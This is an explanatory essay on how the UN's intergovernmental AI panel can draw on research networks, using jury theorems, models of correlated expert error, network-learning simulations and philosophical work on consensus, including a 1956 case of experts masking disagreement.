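# How an intergovernmental AI panel can use worldwide research networks to keep its science sound

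## What an intergovernmental AI panel does and how research networks feed it

An intergovernmental AI panel is a group of experts that governments set up to report what researchers know about artificial intelligence (AI). Its reports, called assessments, weigh existing research for decision-makers and contain no new research. The United Nations' panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the UN AI panel), has 40 members, who took up their posts in February 2026. Forty people cannot follow a field that runs from chip design to child development, so the panel has to draw on research networks, which are standing groups of researchers or institutions across several countries. The members must then agree on a text. They can misjudge the science, or judge it well but publish wording that hides how far they disagree.

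### What an assessment is for

Much of the practice of assessment comes from environmental science. *Environmental assessment*, a glossary entry in the UN Environment Programme's seventh *Global Environment Outlook* (GEO-7), defines an assessment as experts applying their judgement to existing knowledge to answer questions that matter for policy. The experts quantify their confidence where they can and separate what researchers widely accept from what is unknown or disputed, so an assessment that leaves out the disputes is incomplete by this definition. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, credit assessments with bringing competing claims into direct confrontation and sharpening disagreements. Farrell, Jäger and VanDeveer, in *Overview*, use "assessment" to mean the entire social process in which people organise, evaluate and present expert knowledge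 on a policy problem. On that view, who took part and who had the chance to object matter as well as the final text.

Two international assessments of AI now run side by side, the UN AI panel's annual report and the International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report for short). The UK government first commissioned the AI Safety Report after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

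Governments want such reports partly because it is hard to know when to act, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave its people exposed to harm. Governments also want help coordinating, since their interests and views of the risks differ. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argues from the experience of climate change that a shared, science-based understanding is an important first step toward acting together. Countries without large AI laboratories have a further interest in more equal access to information. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel presents it as a way to provide this, since every member state gets the same assessment at the same time.

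None of this gives an assessment body the power to make rules, and governments have usually kept assessment and rule-making separate on purpose. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, trace the separation to the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, which dates from 1955. The committee evaluates the sources and effects of radiation but leaves standards to regulators such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which use its findings. Velasco and colleagues credit this arrangement with keeping the committee trusted through periods of geopolitical tension. It also means that the committee depends on others to act.

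Later bodies worked more closely with governments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988, has 195 governments approve each summary line by line before publication. The biodiversity platform, founded in 2012, broadened its evidence to include Indigenous and local knowledge, which made its assessments richer but the evidence harder to reconcile.

### The mandate and members of the UN AI panel

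The legal basis of the UN AI panel is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. It provides for 40 members who serve for three years in their personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. Their main duty is to produce an annual summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the panel may tell a government what research shows about a method of testing AI models, but must let the government decide whether to require the test. The panel can also produce thematic briefs on single issues when it thinks them necessary. Its mandate covers only the non-military domain, which excludes autonomous weapons.

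The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. They present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties that the same resolution created, and they report to the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear its views. They can form working groups, and they "may also consult informally with external experts". The resolution contains little else on research networks. It does not require the panel to seek outside help, send out drafts, or answer the criticism it receives.

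To select the first members, the Secretary-General's office ran an open call that drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* asked for expertise in AI itself, in applied fields such as health and agriculture, and in related fields such as economics, ethics and law. The positions were unpaid, and UN staff could not apply. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation. All candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so while they serve.

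The panel's members are 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions. At their first meeting, in March 2026, they elected Bengio, of Canada, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Bengio now leads both international assessments, so neither is a fully independent check on the other.

The cap on nationality does less to diversify the panel's perspectives than it may seem to. Four of the 40 members hold primary posts at large US technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. At most two members can be American, so at least two of those four count as members from other countries. Nationality is a poor measure of whose data and assumptions a person works with every day, so members from different countries can still share blind spots.

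The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issues its findings without approval from governments or the UN secretariat, which only supports the work. This protects the science from bargaining between states, but it also means that governments don't check the summary line by line, as they do for the climate panel. The AI panel therefore relies more on the criticism it seeks out. Its small size adds to that reliance. Its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 covered seven domains, and an even split of its 40 members would leave fewer than six for each. The panel has said it will deepen its evidence through consultations and engagement with the scientific community before its next annual report, planned for the Global Dialogue of May 2027.

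### Kinds of research network

National academies elect established researchers, and international scientific unions each bring together the practitioners of one discipline. The International Science Council unites academies and unions worldwide, while the InterAcademy Partnership unites academies alone. Two academies, the Royal Society in Britain and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, were among the reviewers of the 2026 AI Safety Report. Academies cover many fields, so a panel with a chapter on farming or labour markets can use them to reach agronomists and economists who are unlikely to attend AI conferences. But academies elect people for past achievement, and companies hold much of the newest evidence on AI, so academies are probably a better source on the effects of AI than on its latest capabilities.

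Regional AI research communities know things that the large laboratories do not study. Masakhane's researchers build language technology for African languages, and the Deep Learning Indaba gathers machine-learning researchers from across Africa. Their knowledge matters because AI use is uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A study of office workers in a high-use country may be sound and still mislead a ministry in a low-use one. The AI Safety Report had a few readers who could raise such points, including the African Centre for Technology Studies and the company Digital Umuganda.

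Governments have their own network of public bodies that test advanced AI models. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which issued a joint mission statement in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and all Latin American countries are absent.

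The network is useful to a panel because it makes test results comparable. Two institutes can test the same model and get different scores because one allowed it more computing time or marked the answers more strictly. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the network's first guidance document, which covers how evaluators pick a benchmark, set up and score a test, and draw out the best performance a model can give. The Canadian institute argues for openness about methods but would have evaluators withhold sensitive details, such as test questions on biological or chemical hazards. A panel may therefore receive a conclusion from these institutes without the material it would need to check it.

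The loosest kind of network is a meeting that issues a joint statement and then disperses. The Singapore Consensus of 2025, a list of research priorities for AI safety, came out of such a conference. Joint statements are quick to produce and show what a group of specialists will put their names to, though the organisers chose whom to invite. Being named on a document also does not always mean agreeing with all of it. The paper by Pouget and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop in July 2024, has a notice near the top that authorship does not imply agreement with every point, so its long list of authors does not show how many people support any particular claim.

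### Four ways to consult a network

A research network can nominate people, supply evidence, review drafts or give private estimates. Each contribution comes at a different stage of the panel's work and guards against a different fault.

The first way networks can help is by nominating experts, which addresses gaps in the panel's membership. Velasco and colleagues note that Global North perspectives dominated early bodies such as the radiation committee, with limited input from developing countries. A network that nominates experts can bring in people whom the usual circles overlook, but it can also bring in people with interests of their own. When the General Assembly appointed the UN AI panel, Ukraine objected that the expert Russia had nominated helped to run a leading state-owned bank. Choosing the right people is also not enough, because nomination does nothing about mistakes that all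 the nominees share.

An assessment body does no research, so its members can weigh only the evidence that reaches them. Research networks can send in material that members might otherwise miss, such as a study in Portuguese or an unpublished test result. Networks can also produce evidence that doesn't exist yet. The second edition of the AI Safety Report, for example, drew on new work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute to add specific scenarios and forecasts. The risk is that the evidence will be slanted, because those with the time and money to submit it will submit the most.

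In external review, people who did not write a draft criticize it in writing to catch errors, such as a misread study or a finding stated more firmly than the data allow. How well this works depends largely on who decides what to do with the comments. In the AI Safety Report, the writers and the chair consider the feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate", so they judge objections to their own work. The National Academies' *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) includes among the elements of a good assessment an independent review process monitored by a balanced panel of review editors. The editors are there to prevent inconvenient comments from being ignored.

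Private estimates can reveal unspoken disagreement that review can miss. In a method called expert elicitation, someone asks each expert separately, usually for a probability, and then combines the answers. A member who would not contradict a prize-winning co-chair aloud may still write down a different number. The spread of answers matters as much as the average. Suppose six of ten experts put the chance of some harm at 5% and four put it at 80%. The average is 35%, which none of them believes, and a panel that published only that figure would conceal the split. Elicitation records what experts think before drafting starts to smooth over their differences, though it does not make them better informed.

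### Consensus, majority and unanimity

Once the evidence and the comments are in, the members have to settle on a text, and three words for agreement are easily confused.

- Consensus means that no member blocks the text: the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, because no state asked for a vote.
- A majority means that more members vote for a text than against it: the General Assembly appointed the UN AI panel's members by 117 votes to 2.
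- Unanimity means that every member holds the stated view: the panel would be unanimous on a forecast if all 40 members, each asked alone, gave it as their own.

The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* distinguishes consensus from unanimity. States can let a resolution pass and still have reservations about parts of it, which they may explain for the record. That happened with resolution 79/325, though the resolution's text does not show it. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" and asked others not to mistake this for giving up its core priorities, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

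A vote produces a count, but the count also needs careful reading. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* lists Paraguay and the United States as voting against the appointments and Tunisia and Ukraine as abstaining. With the 117 votes in favour, 121 of the 193 member states recorded a position and 72 did not. UN rules count only yes and no votes when determining a majority.

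The need for consensus also changes what people write. The United Nations' *Action Phase* explains that one formal objection is enough to block consensus under UN practice, and delegations use that power to extract concessions. If the rules allow a vote, a delegation that holds out too long risks losing what it has gained, so it has reason to compromise. The usual result is a text that everyone can tolerate. That is fair for a diplomatic resolution, since states are more likely to carry out what they helped to word, but more doubtful for a scientific finding. Experts might soften "likely" to "possible" to keep one colleague's agreement, even though the evidence is no weaker.

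Standards bodies define consensus differently. Their definition, reproduced in Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), requires the absence of sustained opposition "by any important part of the concerned interests". A lone dissenter might not count as an important part, so the same draft could fail at the UN and pass at a standards body. Scientists use the word for what a field comes to accept after repeated studies by different methods, such as the finding that approved genetically modified crops are no riskier to health than conventional ones. This kind of agreement doesn't require a committee, and a committee can agree on a text about a question that the field hasn't settled.

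Resolution 79/325 does not specify which rule the 40 members should follow among themselves. On the day they were appointed, Britain's representative urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish what they decided.

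## Mathematical models of when more experts make a panel more accurate

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, calculated how likely a majority vote is to be right. Mathematicians have studied since then whether a panel makes fewer mistakes when it consults more people. Many of their models are simple enough to work by hand. In most of them, the benefit of adding people depends heavily on whether the newcomers tend to make the same mistakes as those already there.

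### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a panel votes yes or no on a question with a correct answer, such as whether a certain AI model can finish a certain task without help. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the voters are independent, meaning that knowing whether one is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows without limit (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

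If three voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time. This is the chance that all three are right (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432). The same calculation gives about 90% for 41 voters (the UN AI panel has 40 members) and about 98% for 101. The group does better than its members because different people are wrong on different questions, so a majority is rarely wrong on the same one. A group whose members are usually wrong does worse than they do. If each of the 41 were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 10% of the time.

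Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A secret ballot prevents experts from copying each other, but even experts who never speak can err together if something has misled them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even noise or heat in the room as possible causes. For example, if all 41 experts have read the same flawed study, they can still repeat its mistake in a secret ballot.

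Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for this. They assume only that the votes are independent once the shared circumstances are fixed, and that those circumstances help the voters more often than they mislead them. Adding voters still raises accuracy, but only towards a limit below 100%. For example, suppose the published evidence is sound on 80% of questions, where each expert is right 70% of the time, and misleading on the other 20%, where each is right 30% of the time. Each expert is then right 62% of the time overall. Someone who took the 41 experts to be independent would expect their majority to be right about 94% of the time, but it would be right just under 80% of the time. Adding more experts who read the same evidence could not raise that above 80%, so to do better the panel would need better evidence, or evidence with different faults.

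### How many independent experts a panel is worth

A short formula shows how much shared mistakes reduce the accuracy of a panel's numerical estimates. Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity, such as the share of a country's office workers who use AI every week. Each expert's errors average zero over many questions, and all the experts' errors have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The errors of any two experts have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if *r* is 1, all the experts make the same error every time.

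When the experts are independent, averaging *n* estimates divides the error variance by *n*. When they are correlated, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The group is therefore only as precise as a smaller number of independent experts, namely

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which calls the resulting upper limits on precision "remarkably low". With *r* at 0.3, 40 experts are equivalent to 40 / 12.7, or about 3.1, independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to about 3.3. The total can never pass 1/*r*, which here is 3.33, however many people the panel adds. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) explains geometrically why an extra correlated expert usually adds so little.

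The total rises much faster if some experts come from a community that makes different mistakes. The table applies the same reasoning to several mixes of experts, with a correlation of 0.3 within each community.

| Who gives estimates | Worth in independent experts |
|---|---|
| 40 experts from one community | 3.1 |
| 1,000 experts from one community | 3.3 |
| 35 from one community and 5 from another with unrelated errors, all 40 estimates counted equally | 4.0 |
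| The same 35 and 5, with each community averaged first and the two averages weighted by their precision | 5.4 |
| 20 from each of two communities, with a correlation of 0.1 between them | 4.6 |
| 20 from each of two communities with unrelated errors | 6.0 |

A panel should therefore consult networks that rely on different data and methods from one another. Replacing half of a 40-person group with people from an unrelated community nearly doubles the group's value, while adding 960 colleagues from the same community achieves almost nothing. How the panel uses a small network also matters, as the rows with 35 and 5 experts show. Five African language researchers added to a large pool of laboratory scientists would have little effect on the average. They would contribute far more if the panel asked them as a group and set their answer beside the laboratory scientists' answer.

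These gains depend on how unrelated the communities' errors are, and even separate networks may share sources of error. An academy in Europe and a university group in Asia, for example, may both depend on test results that the same few companies publish. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two communities' errors reduces the total from 6.0 to 4.6.

Measured correlations are often higher than the 0.3 in the table. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, describes research in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell each year. They all saw the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other research found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. If the *Time* staff's errors were as correlated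 as their forecasts, all 13 would be worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. However, people who are good at a task also agree because they are right, so the correlation between their opinions can overstate the correlation between their errors. The *r* in the formula is the correlation between errors, so it can't be worked out from the panel's agreement alone.

Broomell and Budescu also modeled why experts' opinions are correlated. In their model, each expert forms an opinion by weighing several pieces of information, with some random error. Opinions become more alike when the pieces of information are correlated and when experts give them similar weights. The correlation among the pieces of information was central. This suggests first asking the members of a candidate network what they base their views on.

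A panel has to weigh its experts' independence against their skill. Broomell and Budescu cite a 1978 analysis by Hogarth, who measured skill as the correlation between an expert's estimates and the truth. Suppose ten experts each have a skill of 0.5 and their estimates correlate with one another at 0.5. By Hogarth's formula, the skill of their average is about 0.67. Raising each expert's skill to 0.6 would increase that to 0.81, while cutting the correlation between experts to 0.3 instead would increase it to 0.82. A panel could therefore do better by adding a slightly less skilled expert from outside its usual circle than another top expert from inside it, provided the outsider knows the subject.

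### What disagreement adds to an average

The variety of opinion in a group has an exact relation to the accuracy of its average:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates.

Suppose three experts estimate a quantity at 10, 20 and 60, and the true value is 25. Their average estimate is 30, which is off by 5, so its squared error is 25. The individual estimates are off by 15, 5 and 35, and the squares of these errors (225, 25 and 1,225) average about 491.7. The estimates differ from their average by 20, 10 and 30, and the squares of these differences (400, 100 and 900) average about 466.7. Subtracting 466.7 from 491.7 leaves 25, the squared error of the average estimate.

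Social scientists know this as the diversity prediction theorem and associate it with Scott Page, but computer scientists had it earlier. *A detailed derivation of the relationship between generalization error and ambiguity* (Zenobi, 1999) credits it to *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994), which combined the outputs of several neural networks and called their disagreement "ambiguity". The relation holds for any set of numbers, and *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that the estimates need not be independent. It applies only to the mean, so it does not cover the median, which Francis Galton used when he studied a crowd guessing the weight of an ox.

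Because the variance can never be negative, the squared error of the group's average can never exceed the average squared error of its members. According to *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), this does not imply that the group is more accurate than most of its members. If three experts say 24, 26 and 70 and the truth is again 25, their average of 40 is wrong by 15, while two of the three are wrong by only 1.

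*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that variety and individual error can rise together, so the formula does not prove that a more varied group will be more accurate, though advocates of diversity sometimes read it that way. In the earlier example, if the expert who said 60 says 90 instead, the variance of the estimates rises from about 467 to about 1,267, but the average moves to 40 and its squared error rises from 25 to 225. The new estimate adds variety only because it is further from the truth. Variety helps a panel when it comes from knowledge that others lack, but the formula does not distinguish this from variety that comes from ignorance.

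The formula is more useful for understanding what discussion does. Discussion usually brings opinions closer together, which lowers the variance. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) shows that the change in the members' average squared error equals the change in the group's squared error plus the change in the variance. Suppose the experts who said 10, 20 and 60 talk until all of them say 30. Their average squared error drops from about 491.7 to 25, so the members are much more accurate on average. But the panel is no more accurate, because the group's estimate was already 30, and anyone who sees only the final answers misses the warning that the experts began 50 points apart. Experiments on social influence can test whether real discussions also move the average towards the truth.

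### When close contact leads researchers astray

Researchers also learn from each other over time, which the jury theorem and the averaging formulas leave out. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, studied this process in papers published in 2007 and 2010, using a model from economics. In the model, a group of doctors choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new drug that could be slightly better or slightly worse. The new drug is in fact better, but the doctors do not know this. Each doctor starts with a random opinion, prescribes the drug that seems more promising and records the results. The doctors then use their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with to revise their opinions by Bayes's rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence.

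Doctors learn about the new drug only while somebody prescribes it. If a run of unlucky results turns them all against it, nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman compared a network in which everyone sees everyone's results with sparser ones, such as a ring in which each doctor sees only two neighbours' results. The fully connected doctors agreed sooner but were more likely to settle on the worse drug, because a misleading batch of results reached them all at once. In the ring, some doctors did not see those results and kept testing the new drug, and their findings eventually persuaded the others.

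Zollman concluded that a scientific community is sometimes more reliable when its members know less about each other's results, which would be a problem for a panel that wants to bring networks together. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations over a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times per setting. They found that the less connected ring network did better only where learning is hard, which is when the two options are very nearly equal, the researchers are few and each round brings little data.

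Zollman had set the new drug's success rate at 50.1%. With ten doctors who each treat 1,000 patients per round, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the rate was 51% and had disappeared by 52.5%. Larger groups also gained less from the ring. With 100 doctors and a rate of 50.1%, the fully connected network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them. The ring needed an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected network.

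Changing how the researchers behave can even reverse the result. Kummerfeld and Zollman found in 2016 that well-connected groups do better if their members often test the option they currently think worse. Holman and Bruner found in 2015 that connected groups also do better when some participants are biased and try only to persuade the others. The second case seems closer to AI, where companies publish much of the evidence about their own products. A researcher who sees only a company's results and one neighbour's is easier to mislead than one who sees everybody's.

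Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that the benefit of diverse opinions depends on how difficult the problem is, and warns that sparse networks slow agreement and can split a community into camps. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest other ways to keep a community from settling too early, such as having some researchers keep testing the unpopular theory or having everyone agree in advance how much data a conclusion requires. Both let researchers use all the available evidence, so they look like better advice for a panel than keeping networks apart. A panel could recommend that someone keep testing a neglected hypothesis, and could refuse to call a question settled until enough data exists.

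Sharing data is different from sharing conclusions. Zollman illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person privately draws three and then announces, in turn, which colour they think is more common in the bag. Suppose the first three people announce red, and the fourth has drawn two blues and one red. The first speaker must have drawn at least two reds, so the first and fourth draws together contain either three of each colour or four reds and two blues. The second and third announcements, if anything, favour red a little more. The fourth person therefore sensibly says red, as does everyone afterwards who reasons the same way, and the group never learns about the blue marbles they drew. Economists call this an information cascade, and it can lead a group of rational people to the wrong answer.

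If the participants had shown their marbles, or written down their guesses before anyone spoke, the group would have kept the information. This is another reason to use expert elicitation, as long as it happens before the best-known members give their views. A cascade can break if someone has evidence strong enough to outweigh all the earlier announcements, but a panel can't count on having such a person, or on that person being willing to speak.

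Zollman's review also covers models in which people repeatedly adjust their opinions towards those of their contacts. A person with many contacts then has more influence than a person with few, because the same opinion reaches the group by several routes. If everyone is equally reliable, the group does best when everyone has the same number of contacts; otherwise, it does best when the more reliable people have more contacts. Fame is an uncertain guide to reliability, since an expert who advises several AI bodies may deserve the extra influence on some subjects but not on others.

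### What the models leave out

Condorcet assumed that all voters are equally skilled, and his theorem's conclusion that bigger groups do better depends on this. If an expert who is right 90% of the time is joined by two independent colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only about 79% of the time. The panel would do better to ask the first expert alone, but it is hard to know who that expert is. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the philosopher David Estlund's argument that nobody can identify differences in competence beyond reasonable doubt. On many questions about AI, experts have no long record of tested predictions, so a broad group is a reasonable precaution even though a perfectly chosen small one might be more accurate.

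The models also treat skill as fixed, although consultation can change it. Members of a very large body may feel less responsible and put in less effort, and some bodies are too large for useful discussion. In a group of workable size, discussion usually improves each person's judgement by exposing them to evidence they had not seen, but it also makes their judgements more alike. Whether the gain in skill outweighs the loss of independence depends on the group and can't be worked out from the mathematics alone.

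People may also vote or write something other than what they believe, even when they all want the right answer. Suppose a juror on a jury of nine thinks the defendant is guilty. Her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. In that case four competent colleagues believe the defendant is innocent, which might be reason enough for her to doubt her own view and vote to acquit. If everyone reasoned like this, the jury would acquit a defendant whom all nine thought guilty. Such reasoning is probably rare, since many people simply want to vote sincerely. Conflicts of interest are a more ordinary worry for an AI panel, because some members work for companies that the findings may affect. The basic jury theorems assume that everyone wants the group to be right, and they do not describe bargaining over wording.

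Much of what a panel writes cannot be expressed as a number. For example, "Current safeguards are inadequate" combines a factual claim about how often safeguards fail with a judgement about how much failure people should accept. Experts can average their estimates of the failure rate, but averaging their views on the whole sentence has no clear meaning until they agree on what "inadequate" means. A jury theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer regardless of how the group decides, and philosophers dispute whether questions of value have one.

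Some factual claims suit a vote better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts recognising that global temperature will rise, which may be easy, with recognising that it will rise by 2.3 degrees. An expert might be right more than half the time on the broad claim but much less often when the precise one is true. Having more than two options need not be a problem. List and Goodin showed in 2001 that the most popular answer can still become reliable in a large group when each voter is right less than half the time, as long as each is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one. Their result again assumes independent voters, and it covers one question at a time. An assessment contains many claims that depend on each other, and a panel that is competent on the premises of an argument may be much less competent on its conclusion.

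## Philosophical arguments about what expert agreement proves

The mathematical models use experts' votes or estimates to calculate how accurate the combined answer will be. Readers of a finished report start with the agreement. If they know that 40 experts agreed on a sentence but can't check the evidence, they must decide whether the agreement is a reason to believe it. Philosophers have long disputed this. The Roman physician Galen thought that philosophers' constant quarrels showed they lacked knowledge, since mathematicians agreed. John Stuart Mill thought people need dissenters to correct them when they are wrong and to make them justify their views when they are right.

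### When knowledge is the best explanation of agreement

Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that agreement among experts supports their claim only if their knowledge is the best explanation for the agreement. Similarly, a person who finds chewed cheese near a hole in the kitchen wall infers that there is a mouse, because a mouse best explains the cheese and the hole. Miller considers several rival explanations for agreement. The experts may be right by luck, like someone who glances at a stopped clock at the right moment. A shared bias or misleading evidence may have led them all to the same mistake. Or they may have agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth, such as protecting their profession.

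Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold together:

- **Social calibration:** the experts use the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their basic terms.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence:** several different kinds of evidence seem to support the claim, and the experts have not ignored or suppressed evidence against it.
- **Social diversity:** the people who agree differ in background, employer and financial ties.

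The 1994 UN population conference in Cairo probably failed the calibration condition, because delegates agreed on a document while reading terms such as "reproductive rights" in different ways. Experts can meet the condition and still disagree on deeper questions. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they use the same equations, so their consensus covers the equations and their predictions.

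The other two conditions replace a simpler idea, that agreement counts when people reach it independently. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker argued that a large, varied and uncoerced group is unlikely to agree by accident. Miller replies with the history of stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess acid caused them. An influential paper of 1954 seemed to have refuted the rival theory that bacteria were responsible. Physiologists believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies earned more from antacids taken continuously than they could from a single course of antibiotics. These separate influences all favoured the wrong answer. In 1984 Barry Marshall made the case for the bacterial theory by infecting himself with the bacterium and curing himself with antibiotics. Miller therefore wants readers to check how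 varied the evidence is rather than infer it from how varied the experts are.

Varied evidence is not enough to show that a consensus rests on knowledge either. Miller imagines a consensus that secondhand smoke does not cause lung cancer, supported by both population and chemical studies. If tobacco companies turned out to have helped pay for all of these studies, the industry's influence would explain the agreement better than knowledge would.

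All three conditions are matters of degree. If a claim fails them, agreement on it adds nothing to whatever support the evidence already gives, though the claim may still be true.

### A panel that shares one literature

The members of an assessment panel mostly read the same studies. This may help with calibration, but less than one might expect, because a computer scientist and a lawyer can read the same paper and still mean different things by "safe". The members would have to settle on shared definitions before their agreement meant much.

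According to the consilience argument, expert agreement is more convincing when different kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, and the size of the panel matters little. Suppose 40 members read 30 studies and agree that a certain training method makes AI models more truthful. If all 30 studies used the same test questions, the members have one kind of evidence. If some studies instead followed real users for months and others examined the models' internal workings, the agreement is much more convincing, and it would be nearly as convincing with ten members. A list of the kinds of evidence behind a finding is therefore more useful to readers than the number of people who signed it.

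A panel can mislead most easily on the diversity condition. In Miller's tobacco example, a panel balanced by sex, region and nationality would not have helped if it had read only industry-funded studies. The UN AI panel's membership rules diversify the people who read the evidence, but the condition applies just as much to the people who produce it. Diverse readers can notice an overlooked study or question an interpretation, but they can't remove correlated errors already in the data.

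A panel's agreement is good evidence of what the literature supports and weaker evidence of what is true. A panel could help readers judge how likely each main finding is to be true by publishing the methods and funders behind it, along with any results that contradict it. Few findings about the newest AI models would look well supported, since evidence on new questions is rarely consistent, but the panel would then use the word "consensus" only for findings that are well supported.

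### Accepting a text without believing all of it

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that a group's view is not the sum of its members' beliefs. Her example is two committees with exactly the same members, only one of which has adopted a particular position. On her account, the members jointly commit to letting a claim stand as the group's position. They rely on it in the group's work and defend it when they speak for the group, whatever they think privately.

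Miller follows K. Brad Wray in calling this acceptance rather than belief. People can decide to accept a claim because it serves a purpose, but they can't decide to believe one. Some eighteenth-century scientists thought that heat really was an invisible fluid called caloric and others thought of the fluid only as a useful device, but all of them reasoned with it.

Members can honestly accept a text in this sense, and 40 people could hardly write a long report otherwise. But Condorcet's theorem is about voters who each report what they think. Forty members who let a sentence stand have not each voted for it, so the theorem gives readers no reason to trust the sentence more because there were 40 of them.

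### How geneticists masked a disagreement about radiation

*Masking Disagreement among Experts* (Beatty, 2006) examines how a real committee chose between presenting a consensus and reporting its disagreements. The committee, a panel of geneticists convened by the US National Academy of Sciences, reported in 1956 on the hereditary effects of atomic radiation. It recommended that people receive, on average, no more than 10 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) to their reproductive cells from human-made sources by the age of 30.

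The report gave an agreed position on matters such as how many mutations a given dose of radiation would probably cause. According to Dellsén's summary of Beatty's study in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, the panel withheld how much its members disagreed about how to calculate the results and how uncertain those results were. Miller, drawing on the same study, says the geneticists did this because they feared that physicists would claim authority over radiation safety if geneticists seemed divided, and because they believed that the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

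Beatty, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement*, adds that experts who disagree can keep the public's confidence by pointing to a good record of past advice. Experts without such a record have more reason to play down their disagreements. A new AI panel has no such record, and its members come from several professions that could each claim the subject as their own.

A careful reader of the published summary could see that the geneticists disagreed, but not how deeply. The summary acknowledged that they differed over exact numbers, though not over fundamental conclusions. It gave a range of 5 to 150 roentgens for the dose that would double the natural mutation rate, and it mentioned that some members found one way of estimating the total damage meaningless.

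The toxicologist Edward Calabrese later made a more serious charge, that the panel had misrepresented the research and suppressed some members' calculations. Beyea reviewed the record in *Lessons to be learned from a contentious challenge to mainstream radiobiological science* and found that the panel had suppressed no calculations and that the evidence of the time strongly supported its main conclusion. This answers Calabrese's charge but not Beatty's, because a panel can be right about the science and still give a false impression of how confident its members are in a number.

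In *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, Beatty and Moore (2010) propose a way to issue a joint conclusion without such masking. They argue that a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, not from unanimity, and that the deliberation is better if a minority that the others cannot dismiss is still holding out at the end. Under what they call "deliberative acceptance", the group adopts a position and the minority accepts it as the group's. Nobody has to pretend to have been persuaded, so the report can accurately record who still disagrees.

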